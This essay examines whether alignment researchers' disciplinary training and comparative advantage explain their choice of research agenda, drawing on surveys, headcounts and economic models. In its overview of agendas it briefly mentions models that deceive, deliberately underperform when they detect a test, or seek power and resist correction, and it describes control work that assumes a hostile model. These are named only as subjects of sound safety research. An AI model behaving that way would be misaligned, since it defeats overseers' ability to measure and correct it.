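# How disciplinary training and comparative advantage shape which alignment research people do

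## The claim and the choices researchers face

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, including systems far more capable than today's. It is part of the wider field of technical AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a working definition of that field as technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Alignment is a young field, and most people come to it from another subject, such as mathematics, machine learning engineering, philosophy or economics.

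People in the field often say that this earlier training decides what a newcomer works on. They say mathematicians go to agent foundations, the study of what agency and rational choice are, while engineers run experiments on trained models. Philosophers, in this view, take up human values and decision theory (how a rational agent should choose), and economists take up incentives. Career advisers use the idea when they tell people to follow their comparative advantage, meaning to take the work for which they give up less than someone else would. Advocates of mathematical safety research have also used it in arguments about funding. They say the people likely to do such research are less well suited to deep learning, so paying them takes little away from experimental work.

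### What there is to choose from

A research agenda is a sustained programme of work on one approach to making AI systems safe, with its own problems and methods. The boundaries between agendas are loose. Arb Research sorted a year of papers and posts into about 70 agendas, and its companion page, *Methodology*, says it grouped work by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The last criterion matters here because someone can join an agenda to work with particular people as well as to work on its problem.

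Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agency, goals, trust and rational choice are, mostly through reasoning and proof. One group bets, in *Our research agenda*, that general properties of a system, such as how strongly it optimises, determine much of what matters for safety, and that mathematics reveals those properties more efficiently than experiments on existing models do. The group concedes that its problems lack well-defined success criteria because finding the right definitions is itself the problem. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair compares the field to computer science, where a good definition of computation let people make progress on important questions without checking their ideas against the world again. He doubts, though, that Archimedes could have developed computer science by thought alone.

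Theory includes more than agent foundations. *Learning Theory*, a research area of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns how training shapes what a model does in situations unlike its training, where a model that scored well may still act unsafely. Other theorists try to prove that a safety procedure would work given enough data and computing power, or look for ways to predict a network's rare outputs without waiting to observe them.

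Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer the whole network by breaking it into parts and describing what each part computes. Others have settled for simpler tools, such as a probe that detects a single concept (e.g. deception) in the network's internal activity.

Scalable oversight covers methods people can use to judge AI work that is too hard or too plentiful to check directly. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and researchers measure where the supervision fails.

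Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. Researchers measure how long a task it can finish alone, or check whether it has knowledge useful for making weapons or underperforms on purpose when it detects a test. Red teams attack models to see what goes wrong.

Training-based methods change the model itself. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at a Berkeley alignment centre, puts RLHF under value learning, together with constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles. Arb Research puts most such work under "iterative alignment", which it counts as an agenda even though nobody leads it.

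The philosophers and economists in the common claim don't clearly fit any of these families. The closest entries in Arb Research's list are writing specifications and constitutions for models, which is partly a question about values, and the game theory of many interacting AI systems, which an estimated 10 people work on. Any pattern among economists will be based on only a few cases.

### Labels for kinds of work

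Arb Research labels many of the agendas it reviews by general approach: engineering, behavioural, cognitive, or maths and philosophy. A second label, the target case, indicates how optimistic an agenda's assumptions are about the difficulty of the problem. Both labels come from a grid by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The table gives a selection of agendas, with the reviewers' estimates of staffing in full-time equivalents (one is a single full-time worker, or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same).

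| Agenda | What people do | Approach | Target case | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | Behavioural | Average | 100+ |
| Control | Get useful work from a model on the assumption that it is hostile | Engineering / behavioural | Worst case | 5–50 |
| Sparse coding | Split a network's activity into readable features | Engineering / cognitive | Average | 50–100 |
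| Reverse engineering | Work out a network's internal algorithm | Cognitive | Worst case | 100–200 |
| Debate | Set AI systems to argue before a judge | Engineering / cognitive | Worst case | No estimate |
| Tiling agents | Study how a system could modify itself and keep its goals | Cognitive | Worst case | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove when powerful systems would seek power or resist correction | Maths / philosophy | Worst case | 1–10 |

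These labels are not a reliable guide to researchers' disciplines, so the last row does not necessarily contain the mathematicians. The reviewers call the labels a best guess, say that they are not specialists in almost any of the work, and spent about two hours on each entry. The labels also describe the work, and Arb Research did not record what anybody had studied. For example, tiling agents is a theoretical topic close to agent foundations, but it is labeled cognitive, the same as research that takes apart language models.

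Even agent foundations draws on more than mathematics. *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, a course outline from the Moonshot Alignment Program, lists theoretical computer science, decision theory, philosophy of mind and computational neuroscience as its sources. A philosopher or neuroscientist who takes up agent foundations therefore departs less from their training than the common claim suggests.

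### How many people, and where

A count of organisations made in September 2025 puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work, up from about 300 in 2022, with another 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The compiler found organisations by web search and with an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. This is a measure of people at organisations known for AI safety. An academic in the field objected that it misses researchers at universities and companies who do the same work without the name, and expected the undercount to outweigh any overcount. (There is some overcount too. One organisation, Apart Research, appears in the list twice.)

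Other totals are higher. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* gives a figure of 1,250 safety researchers worldwide in 2025, compared with a combined workforce of over 17,000 at the leading AI companies. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do iterative alignment alone, "in some sense", because it includes the teams at most large AI companies that adjust models after their initial training. The September count lists 15 safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. So the size of the field roughly doubles or halves depending on whether company engineers who make chatbots behave better count as alignment researchers. Including them also changes what there is to explain, because many may do this work as part of a job they took at an AI company, without ever having compared research agendas.

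Theory is a small field by either count. In the September list, active organisations classed under agent foundations employ 8 people in total. Those under evaluations employ 100, and those under interpretability employ 122, including all 40 people listed for Anthropic, whose safety staff also work on much else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest agent foundations employer in the list, is listed once as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and again as an advocacy group. In Arb Research's figures, the eight theory entries with a staffing estimate add up to between 14 and 73 people (agent foundations itself has no estimate). The fourteen interpretability entries add up to between about 380 and 930, which is certainly too many, since people appear under several headings and two of the entries list the same ten names.

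The common claim that "mathematicians go to agent foundations" might mean that most people in agent foundations trained as mathematicians, or that most mathematicians in alignment work on agent foundations. The first could easily be true, but these numbers suggest that the second is probably false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one technical safety researcher in ten has a mathematics degree. That makes about 60 people, against 8 posts in agent foundations. The 8 posts leave out researchers who live on grants or work unpaid, but they would have to outnumber the salaried ones several times over for the second reading to be true.

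### Takeoff speed

Researchers' beliefs about the future of AI could instead explain the same choices. One such belief is about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Timelines are a separate question about when AI reaches human-level ability, so someone can expect a fast takeoff forty years from now or a slow one that begins next year.

Many people hold that a fast takeoff favours theory because it gives researchers fewer chances to learn from experiments. In experimental work, researchers build a system, watch it misbehave, find the cause and repair it. This is safe so long as the serious kinds of misbehaviour show up first in systems too weak to do lasting harm. If ten generations of models lie between human parity and a system that nobody could stop, and each generation lasts a year, researchers get ten rounds of repair. If all ten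 generations pass in three months, they get one round or none, and what they learned from the weak systems may not apply to the strong one. They would then need to understand the strong system before it existed, and experiments on its predecessors would not be enough on their own.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* concludes that, for at least some aspects of the design, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. The opposite assumption appears in experimental work, where Arb Research lists "things are generally smooth" among the premises for iterative alignment. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists the same premise under steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. It labels the approach to steering as engineering and the target case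 as average.

I think the link between expecting a fast takeoff and choosing theoretical work is looser than it first looks. The first attempt may have to succeed even if takeoff is slow. If mistakes become permanent beyond some level of ability, people cross that level for the first time only once, whether they took ten years or ten weeks to reach it. Theory is also slow. Even the defenders of agent foundations do not expect it to deliver safety directly within a few years, so someone who expects a fast takeoff *soon* has a reason to leave it alone. Researchers can also prepare for a bad case without proving theorems. Control, in the table above, has a worst-case target, and the people who work on it write code and run experiments. A belief in fast takeoff is a reason to distrust trial and error on weak systems, but it leaves several agendas open.

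If mathematicians also tended to expect a fast takeoff, their belief and their training would predict the same choice of research, and counting who works on what couldn't separate the two effects.

### What "training" means

The word covers at least a degree subject, a skill and a work history. A skill is something a person can do now, such as write a proof, train a network or design an experiment that could fail. A work history is a person's past jobs and projects, along with the colleagues and reputation that came with them.

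Someone with a doctorate in algebra might spend six years writing trading software, teach herself to train language models, and then join an interpretability team. Her move fits the common claim if we judge her background by her skills and last job, but not if we judge it by her degree. Evidence on researchers' backgrounds often fails to separate degrees, skills and jobs, usually because asking about a degree on a form is easier than testing a skill, which takes hours. People also choose what to study. Those who enjoy proof are more likely to study mathematics and more likely to enjoy agent foundations, so they might have ended up in agent foundations even if they had studied something else.

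Training could affect which alignment agenda people work on in four ways. People may pick the work that their existing skills make them good at. They may see the alignment problem in the terms their subject taught them, so that one agenda seems central and another peripheral. Mentors and employers may choose among applicants by skill or credentials, in which case newcomers' own preferences matter less than who accepts them. And moving to an unfamiliar kind of work means losing time, income and standing, so people may stay near what they already do even when they believe something else matters more.

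## What surveys and applicant counts show about background and agenda

The most direct test of the common claim would be a table comparing what alignment researchers studied with the agendas they now work on, but nobody appears to have published one. Several surveys and counts cover part of this, such as opinions about agendas, applicants' interests by gender, and the degrees of a few researchers.

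### What alignment researchers find promising

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers through an online form and gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that virtually all of the respondents found the survey through posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people in the field discuss their work. Most were under 30. About 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

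Respondents rated how promising they found different research directions, then predicted how the rest of the community would rate them. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by methods for controlling a model, such as removing deception or making its goals robust, and then plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves. Theory, which included provably safe designs and corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction), ranked last. Respondents predicted this order accurately.

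The ranking does not show who works on what, since a person can think evaluations are the most promising direction and still work on theory, perhaps because they are good at it. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability ranked well because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. If so, these areas would attract people from any discipline. AE Studio has a stake in this reading, since it favours neglected approaches and expects most of its own to fall under theory.

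More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, although they had expected the community to be lukewarm. In written answers, they asked for more cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law and philosophy, among other subjects. One complained that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate the field. These answers suggest that many researchers think the field is narrow, but they do not show what the respondents had studied.

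Berg and colleagues report respondents' age, gender, politics, experience and role, but give no results by academic discipline. They found that personality scores predicted some of respondents' views better than chance, and degree subject would have been a natural next test. The anonymised answers are public in the *alignment survey dashboard* repository, but its introductory page does not list the questions, and whether the data include degree subject is unconfirmed. The closest item in the published results is a statement that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar field. Women were slightly less likely than men to agree with it.

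### What applicants want to work on

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, compared the percentages of men and women interested in each research direction among the 719 applicants to its Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 programmes who had given their gender. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, skewed most towards men. AI governance skewed most towards women, and a higher percentage of women than men were also interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together.

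MATS suggested that academic discipline might explain the pattern, noting that men make up about 80% of software engineering and physics and about 60% of mathematics, while women make up about 60% of the humanities. The count does not test this explanation. Testing it would require comparing men and women who had studied the same subject. If women with physics degrees chose interpretability as often as men with physics degrees did, discipline could account for the gap.

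The figure for mathematics doesn't fit the guess well. The Summer 2024 applicants included 2.6 men for every woman, so about 72% were men. If the mathematicians who applied had the same gender split as their field, 60% of them would be men, and they would make the group interested in interpretability *less* male than the applicants as a whole. The whole effect would then have to come from software engineers and physicists.

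The interests of the applicants, and of the mentors who wanted to take part, also followed roughly the same order as AE Studio's ranking, with work on understanding existing models ahead of theory. This gives the ranking some support, since MATS found its people in a different way. But listing an interest on an application form is very different from pursuing it as a research career, and applicants may name whatever they think the programme offers. MATS's selection data from 2026 are more direct evidence about skill.

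### Eleven careers

In interviews, Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, asked eleven researchers about their degrees. All had studied at least one scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of doctoral programmes. Almost all the others had a doctorate or were working towards one, often in machine learning.

Some of their paths fit the common claim and others don't. Ramana Kumar's doctoral work was on formal verification and theorem proving, and his first alignment collaborations grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then a centre for agent foundations. Ondrej Bajgar, however, studied mathematics, then worked on machine learning at IBM before starting a doctorate in it. John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist before he took up theoretical work on abstraction.

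In two cases, an interest in AI risk came before the training. Justin Shovelain chose courses in computer science, mathematics and physics because he thought they would help him reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Stephen Casper moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. A survey that recorded only their degrees and current work would make it look as though the degrees led to the work.

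In response to the interviews, a member of Anthropic's staff cited a count in which none of the company's technical staff had a doctorate in machine learning, though it had since hired two people who did. He thought Anthropic was unusual and took its staff's backgrounds as a sign of the field's shift towards experiments. The count suggests that people could do this kind of research without the degree, though they may have learned relevant skills elsewhere.

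Eleven interviewees are too few for percentages, and the interviewer warned that they were not a random sample. They had all made it into the field, so philosophers or biologists who tried to join and gave up would not appear among them.

### Newer surveys

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers, to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The 53 who replied scored each area for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Practical evaluation and monitoring ranked above theory in this survey too, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities.

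But respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, so each area's score came mostly from people who already knew it and may have worked on it. The top-ranked area received a perfect score for importance from three people. That is too few raters to compare how people with different training rated the same area. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year limit also puts slow work at a disadvantage.

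The newest survey comes closer to relating researchers' fields to their choice of methods. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Among those surveyed, 32 called their main research area technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative (concerned with values and ethics). The technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less than the others did, and collaborated across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues attribute the differences of opinion largely to incompatible ideas of good evidence and to unfamiliarity with the methods.

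Their groups, however, are based on current work, so a philosopher who builds model evaluations could count as technical. The technical researchers may prefer benchmarks to interviews because of their training, but they may also have learned that preference on the job, or have chosen technical work because they never liked interviewing people. The comparison also treats all technical work as one group, so it can't distinguish interpretability researchers from those in agent foundations.

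Groups also differ in what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) draws on a survey of 111 AI experts, about ten of whom worked in AI safety. The safety group knew the ideas of alignment theory better than the academics and industry researchers did, but was slightly less familiar with concepts from empirical machine learning. This may be because people stayed close to what they already knew, or because they learned the concepts their job required.

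Researchers may be able to build the missing table without asking anyone about their background. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) covers 101,919 AI papers and gives each author a disciplinary label based on the fields of their earlier publications. It then compares the make-up of research teams with the attention their papers paid to social questions. Someone could label alignment researchers the same way and sort their papers by agenda. The method would work best for people who published in another field before they came to alignment. A mathematics graduate whose first paper was about language models would probably count as a computer scientist.

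### Two percentages from the same people

Even a complete table would be easy to misread, because "mathematicians go to agent foundations" can be read in two ways that give very different percentages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 500 alignment researchers trained as mathematicians, and that 25 of the 500 work on agent foundations, including 15 of the mathematicians. Mathematicians would then make up 60% of agent foundations researchers, but only 15% of mathematicians would work on agent foundations.

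| Training | Agent foundations | Other agendas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Anything else | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Mathematicians make up 15 of the 25 people in agent foundations, which is 60%. But only 15 of the 100 mathematicians work there, which is 15%. The two figures are linked by the sizes of the groups:

share of mathematicians in agent foundations = (share of agent foundations who are mathematicians × share of all researchers in agent foundations) ÷ share of all researchers who are mathematicians = (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ 0.20 = 0.15

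Among people with other training, 10 in 400 work on agent foundations, or 2.5%. So a mathematician is six times as likely as anyone else to do this work, which is a strong association by the standards of social science. But training is still a poor guide to what any one person works on. Guessing that every mathematician works on agent foundations and nobody else does would be right for 405 of the 500 researchers, while ignoring training and guessing that nobody does would be right for 475.

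To learn where mathematicians go, one would have to start with a list of mathematicians and find out where each of them ended up. Even if most people at an agent foundations workshop have mathematics degrees, that doesn't show that most mathematicians go into agent foundations.

A survey the size of AE Studio's would give only a rough estimate of the association. A representative sample of 125 of these invented researchers would include about 25 mathematicians. Three or four of them would work on agent foundations, as would two or three of the other researchers. If the sample had four mathematicians and two others in that agenda, mathematicians would look eight times as likely to work on it, but with two mathematicians and three others, they would look less than three times as likely.

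### Who answers, and what they call themselves

Survey samples are not representative, since people choose whether to answer. One sceptic suspected that AE Studio had mostly reached junior people with time to spare. The survey team replied that about 80% of respondents received funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. These figures rule out a sample of onlookers, but they do not show whether interpretability researchers were more likely to respond than theorists. LessWrong has long-standing ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so recruiting there should, if anything, have favoured theory, which still came last.

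AE Studio recruited about 250 members of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good) in much the same way, and their answers could be compared with a larger survey. AE Studio's respondents rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. In a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher on the larger survey objected that AI risk was among the top priorities of the more than 500 people in his data who worked for effective altruist organisations. AE Studio answered that the questions differed, because respondents could call every cause promising but could not put every cause first for resources. Sampling from a forum and wording the question differently were together enough to change the order of priorities.

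How respondents were recruited matters in older surveys as well. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares academics with people in industry, using answers that the group AI Safety Support collected in 2021. One of its organisers estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

Self-chosen labels are another source of error. When a reader of AE Studio's recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers*, asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher, the reply encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part. People may describe their discipline just as loosely, which could make training look more decisive than it is. If 40 of the 85 mathematicians outside agent foundations in the invented table called themselves machine learning engineers,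 a survey using those labels would show 15 of 60 mathematicians in agent foundations, or 25%, against 10 of 440 other people, or about 2.3%. The ratio would rise from six to eleven, although nobody had changed their degree or their work.

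## Comparative advantage as a model of who should do what

Economists have a theory of how to divide work among people with different skills. With one change, the theory also predicts what they will do if each chooses alone. The advice to follow one's comparative advantage draws on this theory but is sound only under certain conditions.

### Ricardo's two countries

The theory goes back to David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, yet both countries gain if Portugal makes wine and buys cloth from England.

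They gain because Portugal gives up less cloth than England does to make the same amount of wine. The 80 men who make Portugal's unit of wine could instead make 80/90, or about 0.89, units of cloth, while England's 120 winemakers could make 1.2. Portugal therefore has the comparative advantage in wine and England has it in cloth. If each country makes one unit of each good, they have two units of each between them. If all 220 English workers make cloth and all 170 Portuguese workers make wine, they have 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine.

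In a footnote, Ricardo applied the idea to two men who can both make hats and shoes. One is better at both, by 20% in hats and by 33% in shoes. Ricardo thought it would benefit both men if the better one made only shoes and the other only hats.

The argument assumes that capital and workers stay in their own country. Ricardo wrote that if they could move freely, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. An employer with two research posts may have similar freedom in choosing whom to hire. If she can find two people who are strong at both jobs, she has no reason to hire a third who is weaker at both, whatever that person's comparative advantage.

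Comparative advantage does not depend on trade. In *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, John Wentworth, a data scientist turned theorist, calls it a principle of optimisation, a way to get the most out of limited resources. This version suits alignment better, since researchers contribute theorems and experiments to a shared aim rather than trading them with each other.

### The Roy model

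The economist A. D. Roy asked what happens when people choose their own occupations. He imagined a society in which everyone either hunts or fishes, and wanted to know whether the best hunters would hunt and the best fishermen would fish. In the Roy model, each person enters the occupation where their own skill, times the value placed on it, is highest. For a researcher choosing between theory and empirical alignment, the rule is:

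choose theory if v_T·s_T > v_E·s_E

Here s_T and s_E are the numbers of theory and empirical results the researcher could produce in a year, and v_T and v_E are the values of one result of each kind. Training mostly changes s. Beliefs about AI change v. For example, someone who expects a fast takeoff may set v_E lower. Dividing both sides puts the person on the left and the work on the right:

choose theory if s_T/s_E > v_E/v_T

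Suppose a mathematician could produce 4 theory results or 3 empirical results a year, and an engineer 1 or 2. Suppose also that an empirical result is worth twice as much as a theory result. Counting a theory result as one unit of value, a year of each person's work is worth:

| | Theory | Empirical work |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Engineer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

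The mathematician has an absolute advantage in both kinds of work. Her comparative advantage is in theory, because she gives up three-quarters of an empirical result for each theory result, while the engineer would give up two. But if they choose alone, both do empirical work, because even her skill ratio of 4/3 is less than the value ratio of 2.

They would choose differently if the value ratio were lower. Both do empirical work when the ratio is above 4/3, and both do theory when it is below 1/2. Only between those values does each do the work they trained for. This matters for the common claim that mathematicians go to agent foundations, because every mathematician in alignment could have a comparative advantage in theory and almost all of them could still sensibly do something else.

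The example also gives one answer to Roy's question. The better theorist does not do theory, because she is also the better experimenter. If she could produce only one empirical result a year, worth 2, she would choose theory. So the people who work on an agenda are not necessarily those who would be best at it. Who does which work depends on how the skills are spread across people, and on whether those good at one kind of work are also good at the other. George Borjas applied the model to migration and added a cost of moving, which keeps some people where they are even when the other option is worth more.

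### One post of each kind

The fullest discussion of how this applies to careers is *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, which Benjamin Todd wrote in 2018 for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Todd argues that comparative advantage matters when members of a community coordinate closely to fill a limited number of posts. Otherwise, he argues, people should work where one more person would have the most impact. He describes the article as research notes and says he is uncertain about much of it. It relies on invented numbers and a few cases from his own circle, and contains no data on how people's careers turned out.

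The example of the mathematician and the engineer fits the second part of his argument. If there is room for any number of empirical researchers, the two produce 10 units by both doing empirical work, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. If there is only one post of each kind, a second person in the same kind of work adds nothing. The best assignment then puts the mathematician in theory and the engineer in empirical work, for a total of 4 + 4 = 8 units. The reverse assignment gives 6 + 1 = 7.

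Assuming that a second person adds nothing is extreme. Todd also tries less extreme formulas on his own example, and the last columns below show two of them applied to the mathematician and the engineer. With diminishing returns, each extra unit of one kind of work adds less than the one before (total value is the square root of the theory units plus the square root of the empirical units). With complementarity, each kind of work makes the other more valuable (total value is the theory units multiplied by the empirical units). The numbers are comparable only within a column.

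| Mathematician | Engineer | Unlimited posts | One post of each kind | Diminishing returns | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Theory | 5 | 4 at most | 2.2 | 0 |
| Theory | Empirical | 8 | 8 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Empirical | Theory | 7 | 7 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Empirical | Empirical | 10 | 6 at most | 3.2 | 0 |

The best assignment is the same under all three limits, but the pair may not reach it if each person takes the open post where they add the most. Suppose the mathematician arrives first and takes the empirical post, producing 6 there instead of 4 in theory. The engineer then takes the theory post, the only one left, and together they produce 7. Because both posts are filled, they can improve on this only by swapping. If the engineer had arrived first, he would have taken the empirical post, the mathematician would have taken theory, and they would have produced 8 without planning.

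Todd adds that the other person has to be willing to respond. If the mathematician will do empirical work regardless, the engineer should take the theory post and add 1, although he would be more useful in the empirical post.

He also suggests asking hiring managers how much you would contribute and how much their other candidates would. As a first pass, he recommends taking the role where the gap between you and the next-best person is largest. In the example, the empirical team would get 6 from the mathematician and 4 from the engineer, a gap of 2. The theory team would get 4 from her and 1 from him, a gap of 3. The test therefore gives the right answer, theory, without requiring her to work out every possible assignment. With more than two people, she would also have to ask what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job, as Todd recommends.

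The gaps also depend on the value of the work. If an empirical result were worth four theory results, the mathematician's lead of one empirical result a year would be worth 4, more than her lead of 3 in theory. It would then be best for her to do empirical work and the engineer to do theory, for a total of 12 + 1 = 13, compared with 4 + 8 = 12 with the roles swapped. Her skills and the number of empirical results she gives up for each theory result would be unchanged. So a change in beliefs about AI can reverse who should do what, even when people coordinate perfectly.

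### Comparative advantage and personal fit

Personal fit is easy to mistake for comparative advantage. Todd defines personal fit as how productive you would be in a job in the long term, relative to the average of the other people likely to take it. If the mathematician and the engineer are the only candidates, she is four times as productive as he is in theory and one and a half times as productive in empirical work, so her fit is better in theory. He is 25% as productive as she is in theory and 67% as productive in empirical work, so his fit is better in empirical work.

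In this case, assigning people by personal fit gives the best result if there is one post of each kind, but not if posts are unlimited, because personal fit doesn't measure the value of the work. Todd corrects for this by multiplying personal fit by the impact of the role. This roughly gives what he calls single-player advantage, meaning the job in which you would have the most impact if you ignored coordination. For the mathematician, that job is empirical work.

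In Todd's example, personal fit and the best assignment conflict. Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. Dave is half as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach, so outreach is the better fit for him. But if there is one post of each kind, he should do research, because together they would then produce 8 units instead of 6.

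Ricardo's footnote about hats and shoes implies the opposite assignment. Carlie would do research, because her percentage lead is larger there (100%, against 75% in outreach). This is right if Carlie can divide her year. She could produce 1 unit of research in one half and 3.5 of outreach in the other. With Dave's 4 units of outreach, the total would be 1 of research and 7.5 of outreach, which is better than Todd's 1 and 7. Todd's assignment is best only if each post takes up one whole person. Many research posts do, so applying Ricardo's percentages directly to them is risky.

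Todd also uses "comparative advantage" differently from Ricardo, to mean the job in which you have the most impact once coordination is taken into account. By Todd's definition, the mathematician's comparative advantage is in empirical work when posts are unlimited and in theory when there is only one post of each kind, whereas by Ricardo's it is in theory in both cases. Advice to follow her comparative advantage can therefore mean different jobs, depending on which definition the adviser uses.

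Personal fit is much easier to judge, since you only need to know where you stand among people in one field. To find your comparative advantage, you also need to know how well everyone else would do in each of their options. Todd therefore suggests starting from single-player advantage and adjusting it when there is good evidence about other people. He did this in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he and a colleague, Matt, were each deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and that Matt could earn more, so Todd took the job. Their case fits the two-person model unusually well because they knew each other and were comparing the same two roles.

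### Demand and the comparison group

West (2022) argues in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* that comparative advantage depends on the demand for a skill as well as its supply. West describes candidates for jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism who overlook demand and assume they should do whatever they are best at. A candidate might be the best in the world at optimising an obscure database that only their current employer uses, and conclude that they should stay there and leave the Centre's jobs to others. West replies that the world may need a mediocre graphic designer at one organisation more than a superb database specialist at another.

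In the Roy model, this candidate has a very large s and a v close to zero. The mathematician might be able to prove 20 theorems a year in a branch of algebra that has no bearing on AI safety, but that ability isn't a reason for her to do it.

West thinks that comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. He tells people to apply and let the hiring manager decide, because usually only the manager knows who else has applied. This advice suits recruiters, and a manager may know little about what the applicants would do elsewhere. But applying produces information that nobody can get by introspection. A software engineer replied to West that he had had little luck with engineering jobs in the effective altruism movement but had won small prizes in its writing contests, and wondered whether his advantage lay outside engineering.

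Comparative advantage also depends on whom you compare yourself with. The pseudonymous D_M_x (2018), in *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, warns that people tend to compare themselves with their friends, who are usually good at the same things. Suppose the mathematician's friends are all stronger theorists, who could each produce 6 theory results or 3 empirical results a year. They give up half an empirical result for each theory result, while she gives up three-quarters. She therefore has a comparative advantage in empirical work relative to them, although she has one in theoretical work relative to the engineer. D_M_x thinks people should usually compare themselves with the whole community whose work they are trying to allocate, unless people outside it could fill the same roles.

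D_M_x also argues that people should be willing to work on causes they don't consider most important, if someone else will do the same in return. Her main example is a machine learning researcher who cares most about animals and a former animal activist who cares most about AI. Each would do more for the other's cause, so both causes gain if the two people swap.

The same could happen within alignment. Suppose the mathematician thinks an empirical result is worth two theory results, while the engineer expects a fast takeoff and thinks it is worth only 0.4 theory results. If each chooses independently, she does empirical work and he does theory, because to him two empirical results are worth only 0.8 of a theory result. They produce 3 empirical results and 1 theory result. If they swap, each does the work they consider less valuable, but they produce 2 empirical results and 4 theory results.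 The total value rises from 7 to 8 by her estimate and from 2.2 to 4.8 by his.

Swaps like this are hard to arrange. One commenter pointed out that if one person pulls out, the other may be left with experience that doesn't help with their own priorities. Another thought researchers would find it harder than operations staff to be enthusiastic about a cause they doubt, because examining their beliefs about the cause is part of their job. That difficulty applies strongly to alignment, where someone who thinks experiments can't teach us much still has to decide which one to run. Still, at least one commenter had worked on biological risks because of comparative advantage, even though he thought AI was the bigger danger.

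### When other people arrive

Your comparative advantage can change even if your skills don't. Ricardo wrote that if England found a better way to make wine, its trade of cloth for Portuguese wine "must immediately cease", and that with a large enough improvement the two countries might swap industries. Researchers take longer to change what they work on than the countries in his example.

One of the first replies to D_M_x objected that people should think about comparative advantage over a whole career. In the commenter's example, C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research, but takes an operations job because the community is short of operations staff. Later, someone better at operations than C joins. By then C would find it hard to go back to research, and it looks as though C should have done research all along.

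The size of the problem depends on when the newcomer arrives. Suppose there is one post of each kind and the mathematician has taken theory. A stronger theorist then joins and could produce 6 theory results a year or 2 empirical ones. The best assignment now puts the newcomer in theory and the mathematician in empirical work, for 6 + 6 = 12 results a year. But if the mathematician has lost her practical skills by then, the engineer keeps the empirical post and the total is 6 + 4 = 10. If she had done empirical work from the start, the total would have been 7 a year instead of 8 before the newcomer arrived, and 12 instead of 10 afterwards.

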